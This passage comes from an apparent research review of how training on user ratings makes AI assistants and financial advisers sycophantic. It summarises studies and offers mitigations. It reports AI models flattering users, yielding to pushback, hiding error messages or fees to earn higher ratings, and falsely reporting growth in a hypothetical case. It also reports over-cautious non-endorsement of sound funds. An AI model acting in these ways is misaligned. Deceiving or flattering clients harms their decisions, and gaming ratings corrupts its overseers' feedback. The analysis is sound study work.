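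Few clients rate enough answers to train a model this way, but a product can still personalise answers by giving the model a description of the client. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them since replaced, by placing a one-paragraph user profile directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The users were fictional, and the effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the question, so the increase in real products may be smaller.

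### When training makes agreement more common

A real model can reassure or correct a client in thousands of ways, some much better than others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training increases agreement in this more general case. They consider only questions in which the user states or implies a false belief, and define a model's sycophancy as how often it endorses that belief.

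Raters show whether they favor agreement only when they compare an answer that agrees with the client to one that corrects the client. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. They then average over all the pairs, giving more weight to answers that the starting model gives more often. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing answers minus the mean reward for correcting ones, so a bias in the comparisons carries over into the reward.

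Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower mean score if a few of the agreeing answers score far below a correction. Suppose nine in ten of the model's reassuring answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time. The other one in ten promise that the share is bound to recover and win only 1% of the time. Together, the reassuring answers win about 54% of comparisons, but their mean score gap in log-odds is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09.

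That negative mean would reassure a developer more than it should, because it only determines what happens when beta is very large and training barely changes the model. In general, training makes agreement more common on a question exactly when

average of exp(r/beta) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/beta) over correcting answers

Both averages weight each answer by its starting probability. (Shapira and colleagues' beta is the inverse of the one used here.) The exponential gives the highest-scoring answers most of the influence, especially when beta is small. In the example, training reduces reassurance only if beta is above about 10. When beta is 0.1, the crude promises almost disappear, the tactful answers become more common, and reassurance rises from 30% to 96%. So training on ratings can remove the most obvious flattery while making flattery as a whole much more common.

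Shapira and colleagues add that training amplifies the bias almost not at all if the starting model is so confident that the user's beliefs don't affect its answers. In the two-answer example, the model would have to be extremely confident, because one that reassured just 1% of the time before training would still reach 37% at a beta of 0.1.

A developer can create the same bias without further training by having the model write several answers and showing the client the one with the highest score. If the model reassures 30% of the time and every reassuring answer outscores every correction, picking the best of eight answers produces reassurance 94% of the time. Gans argues that developers should often apply preferences after training like this, because objectives change and a separate scorer is easier to adjust. A biased scorer would be easier to replace than the model would be to retrain,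 but clients would see much the same flattery until someone replaced it.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took quiz questions with known answers and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or told the model that its first answer seemed wrong and asked whether it was sure. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The correcting answers had the higher mean score on most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher on 30% to 40% of all questions.

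The score gap also predicted how a model's behaviour would change. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of candidates made a separate model more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. That model was also more sycophantic after RLHF training than before it.

These experiments are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in commercial products. The reward models were small, and the agreeing and correcting answers were generated with different instructions, so part of the gap could reflect tone. Quiz questions also have correct answers that a reward model may have learned. Advice on whether a particular client should sell a losing share is harder to check, so tone and agreement could affect its score more.

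### How strongly people prefer agreement

The invented 60–40 split is close to some real ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored the answers in three datasets of human comparisons by how much each agreed with the user. When one answer agreed more than the other, people preferred it about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. They preferred it 52.5% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

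Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider this weak evidence that human feedback teaches flattery. In many comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. The preference was small, but under the tilt formula even a 52.5% majority would raise reassurance from 30% to 54% at a beta of 0.1. If people prefer agreement mainly when the user is right, magnifying that preference does some good. The danger is that the reward model also scores agreement higher when the user is wrong.

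Raters' preference for agreement with mistaken users varied widely across datasets. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by a margin of 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 points in HH-RLHF, but slightly preferred the less agreeable one in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, the overall preference for agreement rose from 8 points on low-stakes questions to 16 on high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 13 to 3. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users, while HH-RLHF's paid raters judged answers as though they had written the requests. People may prefer agreement more when the problem is their own, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

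Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture, which they have not tested. They expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will often favour an answer that repeats it. An AI adviser's clients nearly always rate answers to their own questions.

### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They consider every possible model that endorses users' false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Among these, they choose the one with the smallest KL distance from the ordinary trained model, so that it keeps as much as possible of what training achieved. They prove that there is exactly one such model, and that a developer could reach it by subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

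penalty = beta × ln(average of exp(r/beta) over agreeing answers / average of exp(r/beta) over correcting answers)

If this is negative, training would not have increased agreement, and the penalty is zero. In the two-answer example, the penalty is 0.405 at any beta, which cancels the score gap exactly and returns reassurance to 30%. In the example with tactful and crude reassurance, the penalty also returns total reassurance to 30%, but nearly all of it is tactful, because the penalty doesn't change how reassuring answers rank against each other. Calculating a penalty for every question would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all false-belief questions.

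They did not train a model with this correction, though they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. The correction is also meant only to stop training from making the model more sycophantic, so if the starting model already endorses a popular investment mistake half the time, the corrected model may continue to do so.

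In finance, the hardest part would be deciding when to apply the penalty. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be as subtle as leaving out a risk, and the model may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The developer also has to know which client beliefs are false. "This share is more likely to rise because I paid more for it" is false, but a client who says "I want to keep this share" may not be expressing a belief about returns. Penalizing agreement with both statements would teach the model to argue with clients who understand the risk and have their own reasons for accepting it.

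### Three routes from the client to the reward

Raters could give a thumbs-up to a reassuring answer about the losing share for any of three reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

The client may hold a false belief, such as that fallen shares usually recover, and so mistake reassurance for the more accurate answer. This client is trying to reward the truth, so giving raters convincing evidence before they rate would prevent this mistake. Using raters who know enough about investing not to share the belief would also work, but recruiting more lay investors would not.

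The client may also enjoy being agreed with. A client can accept that the purchase price doesn't predict the share's future and still like to hear their patience praised, so evidence won't change that rating. A developer could instead compare answers that are equally warm but give different advice, or use the agreement penalty. Using raters with no money in the share should also help, though perhaps less than hoped, since Shapira and colleagues note that raters may favour a supportive answer even when they don't share the user's belief. Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't guarantee an improvement. In Meta's experiment, the automatically written rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

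In the third case, the answer itself inflates the client's expectations. A client with no prior opinion about a share and no wish for praise reads that it could double within a year, starts to expect a large gain, and gives the answer a thumbs-up as a result. Training on such ratings favours the most exciting forecast that clients will believe. Correcting clients' beliefs in advance may not help, because the answer creates the false belief afterwards. To prevent this, the rating has to depend on something the answer can't influence, such as an independent estimate of the expected return. Another option is to collect the rating after the client has seen a real or simulated outcome.

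### When raters can't see what matters

Inflated expectations are especially hard to correct when the relevant facts are hidden. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave an early mathematical account of what RLHF does in this situation. They assume that a rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and bases the rating on both. Ordinary RLHF treats these ratings as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the model to do what looks best to the rater, which may not be what is best.

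Their main example is a software assistant that can hide error messages. A user who sees no error may assume that nothing went wrong, so the assistant gets better ratings for hiding a failed installation than for reporting it. If the user is suspicious enough of a log with no errors, hiding them no longer improves the assistant's ratings.

The same thing can happen when an adviser recommends a fund. Suppose one fund is expected to earn 6% a year before a fee of 0.2%, leaving 5.8%. Another is expected to earn 7% before a fee of 2%, leaving 5%. The adviser recommends the second fund and mentions only the 7%. A client who thinks there is an even chance of a hidden 2% fee will expect to earn 6%, and will rate this recommendation above an honest one for the cheaper fund. The client would have to put the chance of that fee above 60% to prefer the honest recommendation.

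Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF produces a model that looks best to the rater but isn't, the model must differ from the best one in at least one of two ways. It may lead the rater to overestimate its results more, as in the fund example, or it may give up some real benefit so that the rater underestimates its results less. A financial adviser might do the second by making unnecessary trades so that the client can see work being done. The theorem assumes that what happened completely determines what the rater sees. In another of their examples, a model learns to hide bad luck and to show off good luck even when doing so makes the outcome worse. They also mention, but do not analyse, an AI system that manages a client's assets and falsely reports that they are growing.

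If developers knew what raters believed about things the raters couldn't see, they could account for those beliefs in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, while the version adjusted for the rater's beliefs chose the right one in three. It failed in the other because two different outcomes looked the same to the rater, so the comparisons could not reveal how the rater felt about each. Similarly, a client who never learns about a fund's fee cannot show through ratings how much they mind paying it. Showing raters the fee would solve this. If showing every rater everything is too expensive, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few ratings from fully informed people with many cheaper ones.

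## What users of general AI assistants reward, and what agreement does to their decisions

If users share even a slight preference for agreement, training can produce an assistant that agrees with them almost all the time. It therefore matters whether users have that preference and whether agreement leads them to worse decisions. Most of the evidence comes from general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and from questions that have little to do with money. Users seem to reward agreement, up to a point. It is less clear whether agreement harms their decisions, partly because even a flattering AI can tell people things they didn't know.

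### How thumbs ratings contributed to a withdrawn ChatGPT update

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that when people compared two answers, one of the best predictors of their choice was whether an answer matched the user's views.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days after finishing the release, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and a day later it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

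A few days later, OpenAI explained more fully that the update had combined several changes, including the new reward signal based on thumbs ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores correction 0.3 above reassurance, while the thumbs signal scores reassurance 0.5 above correction. With the primary signal alone and a beta of 0.1, training would cut reassurance from 30% of answers to 2%. If the developer gives the thumbs signal 40% of the weight, the two signals almost cancel out, and training would instead raise reassurance from 30% to 34%.

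User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to launch the update. The small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good, though none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users like the model.

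This is strong evidence that user approval can miss a serious problem. It is less clear how much the thumbs signal contributed, because OpenAI did not report how the same update would have behaved without it.

### Which conversations Claude's users rate highly

Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in everyday use of Claude. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they measured disempowerment potential instead. Examples include an assistant confirming a user's conspiracy theory or telling a user to leave their partner.

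Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant could severely distort the user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software development. When an assistant risked distorting someone's view of reality, it usually did so by endorsing what the user already believed and seldom by making things up.

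The ratings come from a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these, 79.8% got a thumbs-up. The rate was higher among conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether that potential involved false beliefs, value judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues chart these differences without giving exact figures, but with a baseline of 79.8%, none can be larger than about 20 percentage points.

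The study also covered conversations in which the harm seemed to have already happened. The thumbs-up rate was still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. So ratings can reflect harm, but only once the user knows about it. A client who has just read a reassuring answer about a losing share doesn't yet know about any harm it may cause.

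These comparisons don't prove that users liked the distortion itself. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and we can't know how the same user would have rated a different reply. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and the classifier makes mistakes. The topic of conversation is a less likely explanation, since the pattern was consistent across topics.

For each subject, Sharma and colleagues correlated its monthly share of all rated conversations with the proportion of its conversations that had disempowerment potential. Over about 14 months, the correlation was 0.88 for financial services and −0.92 for software development. The finance result might mean that users are drawn to financial conversations in which they hand over more of their judgement. But any two quantities that rise over the same year will be strongly correlated, and disempowerment potential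 was rising across rated conversations in general. Sharma and colleagues add that a positive correlation could appear even if users disliked disempowerment in every subject, as long as they disliked it less in some than in others.

They then tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would filter out the kind of disempowering replies users had rated highly. Claude wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit a disempowering reply from an assistant, and then 32 possible replies to each. The reward model picked the best reply from increasingly large groups of these. If it had penalised disempowerment, its picks should have become less disempowering as the groups grew. They barely changed in either direction. This is better than the thumbs ratings would suggest, but it offers users no reliable protection.

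In one of these conversations, an overwhelmed user who has a report due and hasn't eaten asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both replies recommend eating first. The reward model gave 0.84 to the reply that told the user what to do and −0.14 to the one that returned the decision to the user. If those are Bradley-Terry scores, about 73% of raters would prefer the reply that told the user what to do.

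Those raters might be right. A nervous beginner may be better off with "put this money in a global index fund" than with a list of questions about their values. The grading was also noisy, and two replies with identical advice sometimes got different grades only because one added something like "you know best". Disempowerment potential is therefore only a rough guide to whether financial advice is bad.

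### What agreement does in personal conflicts

An experiment can show whether agreement causes users' approval. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to receive AI replies that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't.

Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers picked 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of them. That is a high rate, even though Reddit voters aren't always right and picking only these posts sets the human endorsement rate at zero.

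The experiments had 2,405 American participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The sycophantic model in that chat endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed participants' answers compared with the other replies.

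| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, the effect was about 1 point on a seven-point scale for being in the right and half a point for willingness to repair. Neither a warmer tone nor a human label made a significant difference. Making a financial adviser sound less friendly without changing its advice would therefore probably not solve the problem.

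Participants trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint covering two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that in both, people rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% higher.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective. One reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When a user asked whether they were wrong to tell their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model replied in neutral, almost academic language that the behaviour seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. A financial adviser could flatter a client in the same way by calling a refusal to sell a losing share "a long-term, conviction-based approach".

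These results cover what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The live chats dealt with fairly minor conflicts where it was unclear who was at fault, partly to avoid distressing participants. People may be easier to sway about such conflicts than about ones where they know they behaved badly.

### Decisions with and without an AI

Cheng and colleagues had no group that decided without AI, so they couldn't tell whether a flattering AI is worse than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a group. Its 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, forecasting the American stock market, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much money to give a stranger. Most of the decisions could affect participants' pay.

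Participants read a description of each decision and indicated which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first chatted with an AI for a few minutes. In some chats the AI behaved much like ChatGPT, while in others it had an extra instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

The ordinary version was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the participant's leaning than when it opposed it. A naturally one-sided question can't explain this gap, because the test compares how the AI treats the same argument with different people. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised were on the participant's side, rising to 77% with the extra instruction.

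To measure the effect on decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who initially leaned in opposite directions. Without an AI, their average choices ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat with the ordinary version of the AI, those leaning towards a higher number chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than they would have without it, and those leaning towards a lower number chose 0.103 higher. The gap shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected the gap to widen.

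The effect did not differ significantly between financial and other decisions. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary version also reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The version with the extra instruction left the gap about the same as without any AI, so its added flattery removed the benefit but didn't make people more extreme than they would have been alone.

Participants did not reward the extra flattery either. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, compared with an overall rate of 65%, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The differences are tiny, but they don't suggest that ratings would push developers towards even more flattery.

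A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement for investors. Many of them make mistakes in the same direction, and two people who share a false belief can move closer together without either becoming more accurate. The gains in accuracy suggest that this wasn't the main reason the gap narrowed, but they come from tasks such as calculating a tax bill, where the AI could work out the answer. No participant had to decide whether to sell a losing share they had owned for years.

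### How people might see through flattery

In Conlon and Schwardmann's simple model, sycophantic advice brings people's views closer together because they expect the flattery and correct for it. Suppose one client thinks 70% of their savings should go into shares and another thinks 30%. An AI adviser estimates that 50% is right, but shifts its advice 10 points towards what each client wants to hear, recommending 60% to the first and 40% to the second.

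If both clients know that the AI usually shades its advice by 10 points, they can each work out that its real estimate is 50%. If they then give its estimate and their own opinion equal weight, they end up at 60% and 40%. The gap between them has halved, exactly as it would have with an honest adviser. In general,

change in gap = w × [2 × (actual shading − expected shading) − original gap]

where w is the weight that clients give to the advice. With equal weight, w is 0.5, which gives the following results.

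| Actual shading | Shading clients expect | Clients end up at | Gap (originally 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 60% and 40% | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 65% and 35% | 30 |
| 25 | 10 | 67.5% and 32.5% | 35 |
| 35 | 10 | 72.5% and 27.5% | 45 |

Clients who take the AI at its word, as in the second row, still move closer together, but less than they should. The third row resembles the version with the extra instruction, which flattered people more than they were used to. Advice drives these clients further apart only if the shading exceeds what they expect by more than 20 points, half of their original disagreement.

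Flattery has a cost in this model even when clients are right about it on average. The weight they should give to the advice is

w = client's uncertainty / (client's uncertainty + AI's error + unpredictability of the shading)

with each term measured as a variance. If the three variances are 100, 60 and 40, the weight is 0.5. If the AI always shaded its advice by the same amount, the last term would be zero, the weight would rise to 0.625, and the gap would shrink to 15 points instead of 20. Unpredictable flattery makes people listen less to advice that still contains useful information.

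The evidence that people correct for flattery is indirect. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than the others did, as they would if experience had taught them how much to discount AI advice. But frequent users also found the chats more useful, and giving the advice more weight would have the same effect. Cheng's participants rated flattering and unflattering AI as equally objective, so they don't seem to have recognised the flattery in the replies they read. They may still have discounted AI advice in general, but that would not protect them from an unusually flattering reply.

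The model also assumes that flattery works by exaggeration, which a client can correct for, but a client can't correct for a risk or a fee that the AI never mentioned. Much of the sycophancy in the experiment did involve leaving out opposing arguments, but participants had already read a full description of each decision and answered questions to show they understood it. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar fund may have no other source for the basic facts, so omissions could do much more harm.

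### Why both results can be right

Both experiments compared a more sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one, and their results agree. Cheng's participants became surer that they were in the right with the more sycophantic AI. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people with opposite leanings were about 0.18 standard deviations further apart after chatting with the more sycophantic version than with the ordinary one.

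The apparent conflict comes mainly from the comparison with no AI, which only Conlon and Schwardmann made. Perhaps flattery left Cheng's participants no less willing to apologise than if they had never consulted an AI, while the less agreeable replies led others to reconsider and become more willing. The comparison with no AI is relevant to a client deciding whether to use an AI adviser at all, but a developer deciding how to train one needs the comparison with a less flattering adviser, and there both experiments count against flattery.

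The studies also tested different amounts of agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared replies that supported the user with replies that didn't, and people preferred the supportive ones. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an AI that mostly supported the user with one that did so even more, and people slightly disliked the extra agreement. Approval may therefore be highest near the level of agreement that current models already provide, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. If they are right, training on ratings won't make advisers ever more flattering, but a developer who offers a less flattering one will get lower ratings. The GPT-4o update is a reason not to rely too heavily on this conclusion, because its test users seemed to like a model that was well past the level of flattery OpenAI considered acceptable.

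The two studies also differed in what people had at stake. Someone describing a fight with a friend is defending their own conduct, and the AI has only their side of the story. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leanings moments earlier, usually had no more than a few dollars at risk, and could learn something from the AI about the problem in front of them. A client with a losing share is between the two, because an adviser can supply facts about diversification, but selling may also mean admitting a mistake. Agreement could therefore do more harm to that client than it did to participants splitting $1,000 between savings and shares, although neither study tested this.

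### How agreeable current models are

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. The newest, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, were leading models as of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary version in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. Varying how much three of the models reasoned before answering made little difference.

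This is the broadest recent comparison, but it would probably miss small changes. In 27% of cases a model raised no recognisable argument on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann counted these as perfectly balanced. They also had to switch to a newer Claude model to rate the models they added after April 2026, so a small recent shift in sycophancy could be hard to separate from the effect of changing raters. The ratings seem reasonable. People who checked a sample of the experiment's chats agreed with the original Claude rater 79% of the time about which arguments had come up, and with each other 73% of the time.

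Developers can make models less agreeable. Stanford reports that Cheng's team modified models to reduce their sycophancy and found that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

Each of the 102 models also saw only a single opening message, with no earlier conversations or information about the user. A financial adviser with access to a client's accounts and past chats knows much more about what the client would like to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph user profile was enough to increase inappropriate agreement in the models they tested. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but in 2025 it had no evidence that this happens in general.

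## Whether language models repeat investors' biases, and whether clients notice bad advice

In the most direct test so far, people who tried two AI financial advisers were more willing to use the one that seemed to help them less. Other studies have found that language models favour famous companies, domestic shares and recent winners, much as people do. Nobody seems to have tested whether the models learned these biases from clients' approval, and some of them have more likely explanations.

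### Clients preferred the less useful adviser

For *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues recruited 64 people at a university and gave each a written description of an investor to play. One investor liked healthcare companies with room to grow, another wanted steady dividends, and a third looked for undervalued companies and could tolerate large swings. Each description implied three preferences without listing them.

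The AI adviser first asked questions to work out these preferences, which usually took about five minutes. The participant then discussed four companies with it, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored each company by how many of the investor's three preferences it met. The closer a participant's ranking was to the expert's, the more the adviser had helped.

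Takayanagi and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and 0 on average when one of them is random. For four companies without ties,

correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10

A participant who swapped the expert's top two companies and got the others right would score 1 − (1 + 1)/10, or 0.8.

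About half the participants compared two AI advisers with different personalities, both running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The researchers instructed one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious, reserved and rather anxious. The comparison had 31 valid participants, each of whom tried both advisers.

| | Extroverted adviser | Conscientious adviser |
|---|---|---|
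| Match with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Willingness to use the adviser (out of 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Overall satisfaction (out of 7) | 5.58 | 5.27 |
| Usefulness of its suggestions (out of 7) | 5.54 | 5.42 |

Participants answered seven questions about the advisers, and only their answers on willingness to use differed statistically significantly between the two. Among participants whose preferences both advisers had understood, the extroverted adviser also received higher ratings for emotional trust. It used more positive words and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious adviser gave a more balanced view. Several participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident.

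The difference in popularity is more certain than the difference in usefulness. If someone ranked four companies at random, the correlation would typically be about 0.58 above or below zero. Averaging over 31 people reduces that error to about 0.10 for each adviser and 0.15 for the gap between them, so a gap of 0.14 could easily be due to chance. But even if the two advisers were equally useful, a developer who chose the one people were more willing to use would be selecting for cheerfulness.

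The other participants compared an adviser that used their preferences with one that ignored them. Their match with the expert averaged 0.31 with the personalised adviser and 0.11 with the other. They rated the personalised adviser significantly higher for providing financial knowledge, but not for usefulness, competence, trust or understanding their needs.

Personalisation helped only if the adviser had understood the client. The correlation was 0.48 when the adviser had picked up at least two of the client's three preferences, and −0.23 when it hadn't, so participants in the second group tended to prefer companies that suited them less well. Judging from the averages, that group had only about seven people, so the negative figure could be due to chance, though the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

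Some of these failures began when participants confused growth shares with value shares, or asked for companies that don't depend on the economic cycle in a sector that does. In other cases the model recorded preferences the participant had never expressed. The AI advisers correctly identified only 53% of the risk-taking investor's preferences. Guessing would have got 50%, and a human expert identified 89%. For the other two investors, the AI advisers identified around 80%.

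Participants were playing someone else and had no money at stake. A real client knows more about their own wishes and has more reason to ask about drawbacks. But they may also already own one of the shares, and could then find a cheerful adviser even more attractive. The two adviser personalities also differed in several traits, so the experiment can't show whether participants responded to warmth, confidence or the lack of bad news.

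Style can affect ratings even when the recommendation stays the same. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) had 285 American adults rate advice on eight financial decisions. The facts, figures and recommendation for each decision were fixed, but the advice came in three styles. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) describes the AI style as neutral and analytical, the expert style as structured and based on principles, and the online community style as informal and based on experience. Style changed how participants judged the message and how safe they thought the advice was. They most often preferred the expert style, even when the advice had no label identifying its author.

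A language model can write like an expert even when its advice is bad. But style, source label and type of decision together explained only 10% to 15% of the variation in participants' ratings of quality, trust and willingness to rely on the advice. Kapadia and colleagues could explain 69% to 83% by adding participants' other judgements, such as whether the advice seemed safe, but participants gave those judgements on the same questionnaire as the ratings.

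### Pushback, misleading preferences and fraud

Clients' poor judgement would do less harm if models gave the right answer regardless of what the client wanted to hear. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, do this when answering two sets of questions about companies' finances. In the harder set, Finance Agent, a model has to find figures in official filings and do calculations with them.

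The researchers applied pressure in three ways. In the first, they told the model that its answer was wrong and asked it to try again. In the second, they also proposed a different, incorrect answer. In the third, they added a description of the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour, written to conflict with the correct answer. The table averages the results over the eight models.

| What the researchers added | Correct on FinanceBench | Correct on Finance Agent |
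|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 52% |
| "Wrong, try again" | 77% | 44% |
| An incorrect answer from the user | 71% | 37% |
| Preferences that conflict with the correct answer | about 40% | 32% |
| The same preferences, after filtering | 65% | 43% |

Direct pushback had little effect on most models' accuracy on FinanceBench, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 87% to 45% when the user proposed an incorrect answer. It had a larger effect on Finance Agent, where the models were less accurate to begin with. Conflicting user preferences usually lowered accuracy more than pushback did. Neither kind of pushback had much effect on GPT-5.2, but its accuracy on FinanceBench fell from 87% to 49% when the prompt included the user's preferences. Adding irrelevant, neutral text barely changed the results, so longer prompts alone don't explain the drops.

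Clients would rarely know that their preferences had influenced the advice. On FinanceBench, only 23% to 49% of the models' answers mentioned the influence of the user's preferences.

The filter is a second language model that removes biasing information before the prompt reaches the main model. On FinanceBench it recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy. Zhao and colleagues say that some of the preferences were too technical for the filter to detect. Filtering suits these questions better than it would suit advice, because the right portfolio depends on the client, while a company's debt is the same whoever asks. Deleting "I'm sure this share will recover" would be useful, but a filter that also deleted "I need this money in two years" would make the advice worse.

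Models have done much better at warning investors who are enthusiastic about a fraud. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) tested seven AI systems in 3,360 conversations about twelve investments, which were legitimate, risky or fraudulent. Half of the simulated investors asked for an honest assessment, while the others were already enthusiastic. Before collecting data, Powdthavee predicted that enthusiasm would weaken the warnings. But on a scale from 0 to 5, warnings about the frauds averaged 4.64 for enthusiastic investors and 4.57 for neutral ones.

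None of the AI systems endorsed a fraudulent investment in its first reply. When 1,201 people took the same advisory role, 13% to 14% of those who saw a fraudulent investment endorsed it, even though most participants scored well on financial literacy. When the investor pushed back, 16% to 26% of people said they dropped their warnings, while at most 8% of AI replies dropped them. The participants were lay people, so the comparison does not show that AI is better than professional advisers.

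After one message of pushback, the average strength of warnings from GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, fell by 2.33 points, while warnings from Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger. But even before any pushback, Gemini gave much weaker warnings than Claude about medium-risk investments, such as a property fund that used borrowed money. Training Gemini to stand up to clients would not fix that, because it had underestimated the risk without any pressure from them.

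Fraud may be easier for models to handle because it has recognisable signs, such as a promise of 40% a year without losses. Powdthavee suggests that developers train models to put avoiding harm ahead of pleasing the user, so obvious danger may override the tendency to agree, though the study did not test this explanation. A client's wish to keep a losing share until it recovers has no such signs, so an adviser could agree without seeming to do anything dangerous.

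Caution can also harm clients. The AI systems endorsed the legitimate investments (an American index fund, a government bond fund and a global share fund) in 44% of conversations, compared with 78% for people. The AI systems gave almost no warnings about these funds, so many of their other replies were probably neutral. But a neutral reply about a global index fund could mean that a nervous client whose savings are all in cash misses a chance to start investing.

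### What language models recommend

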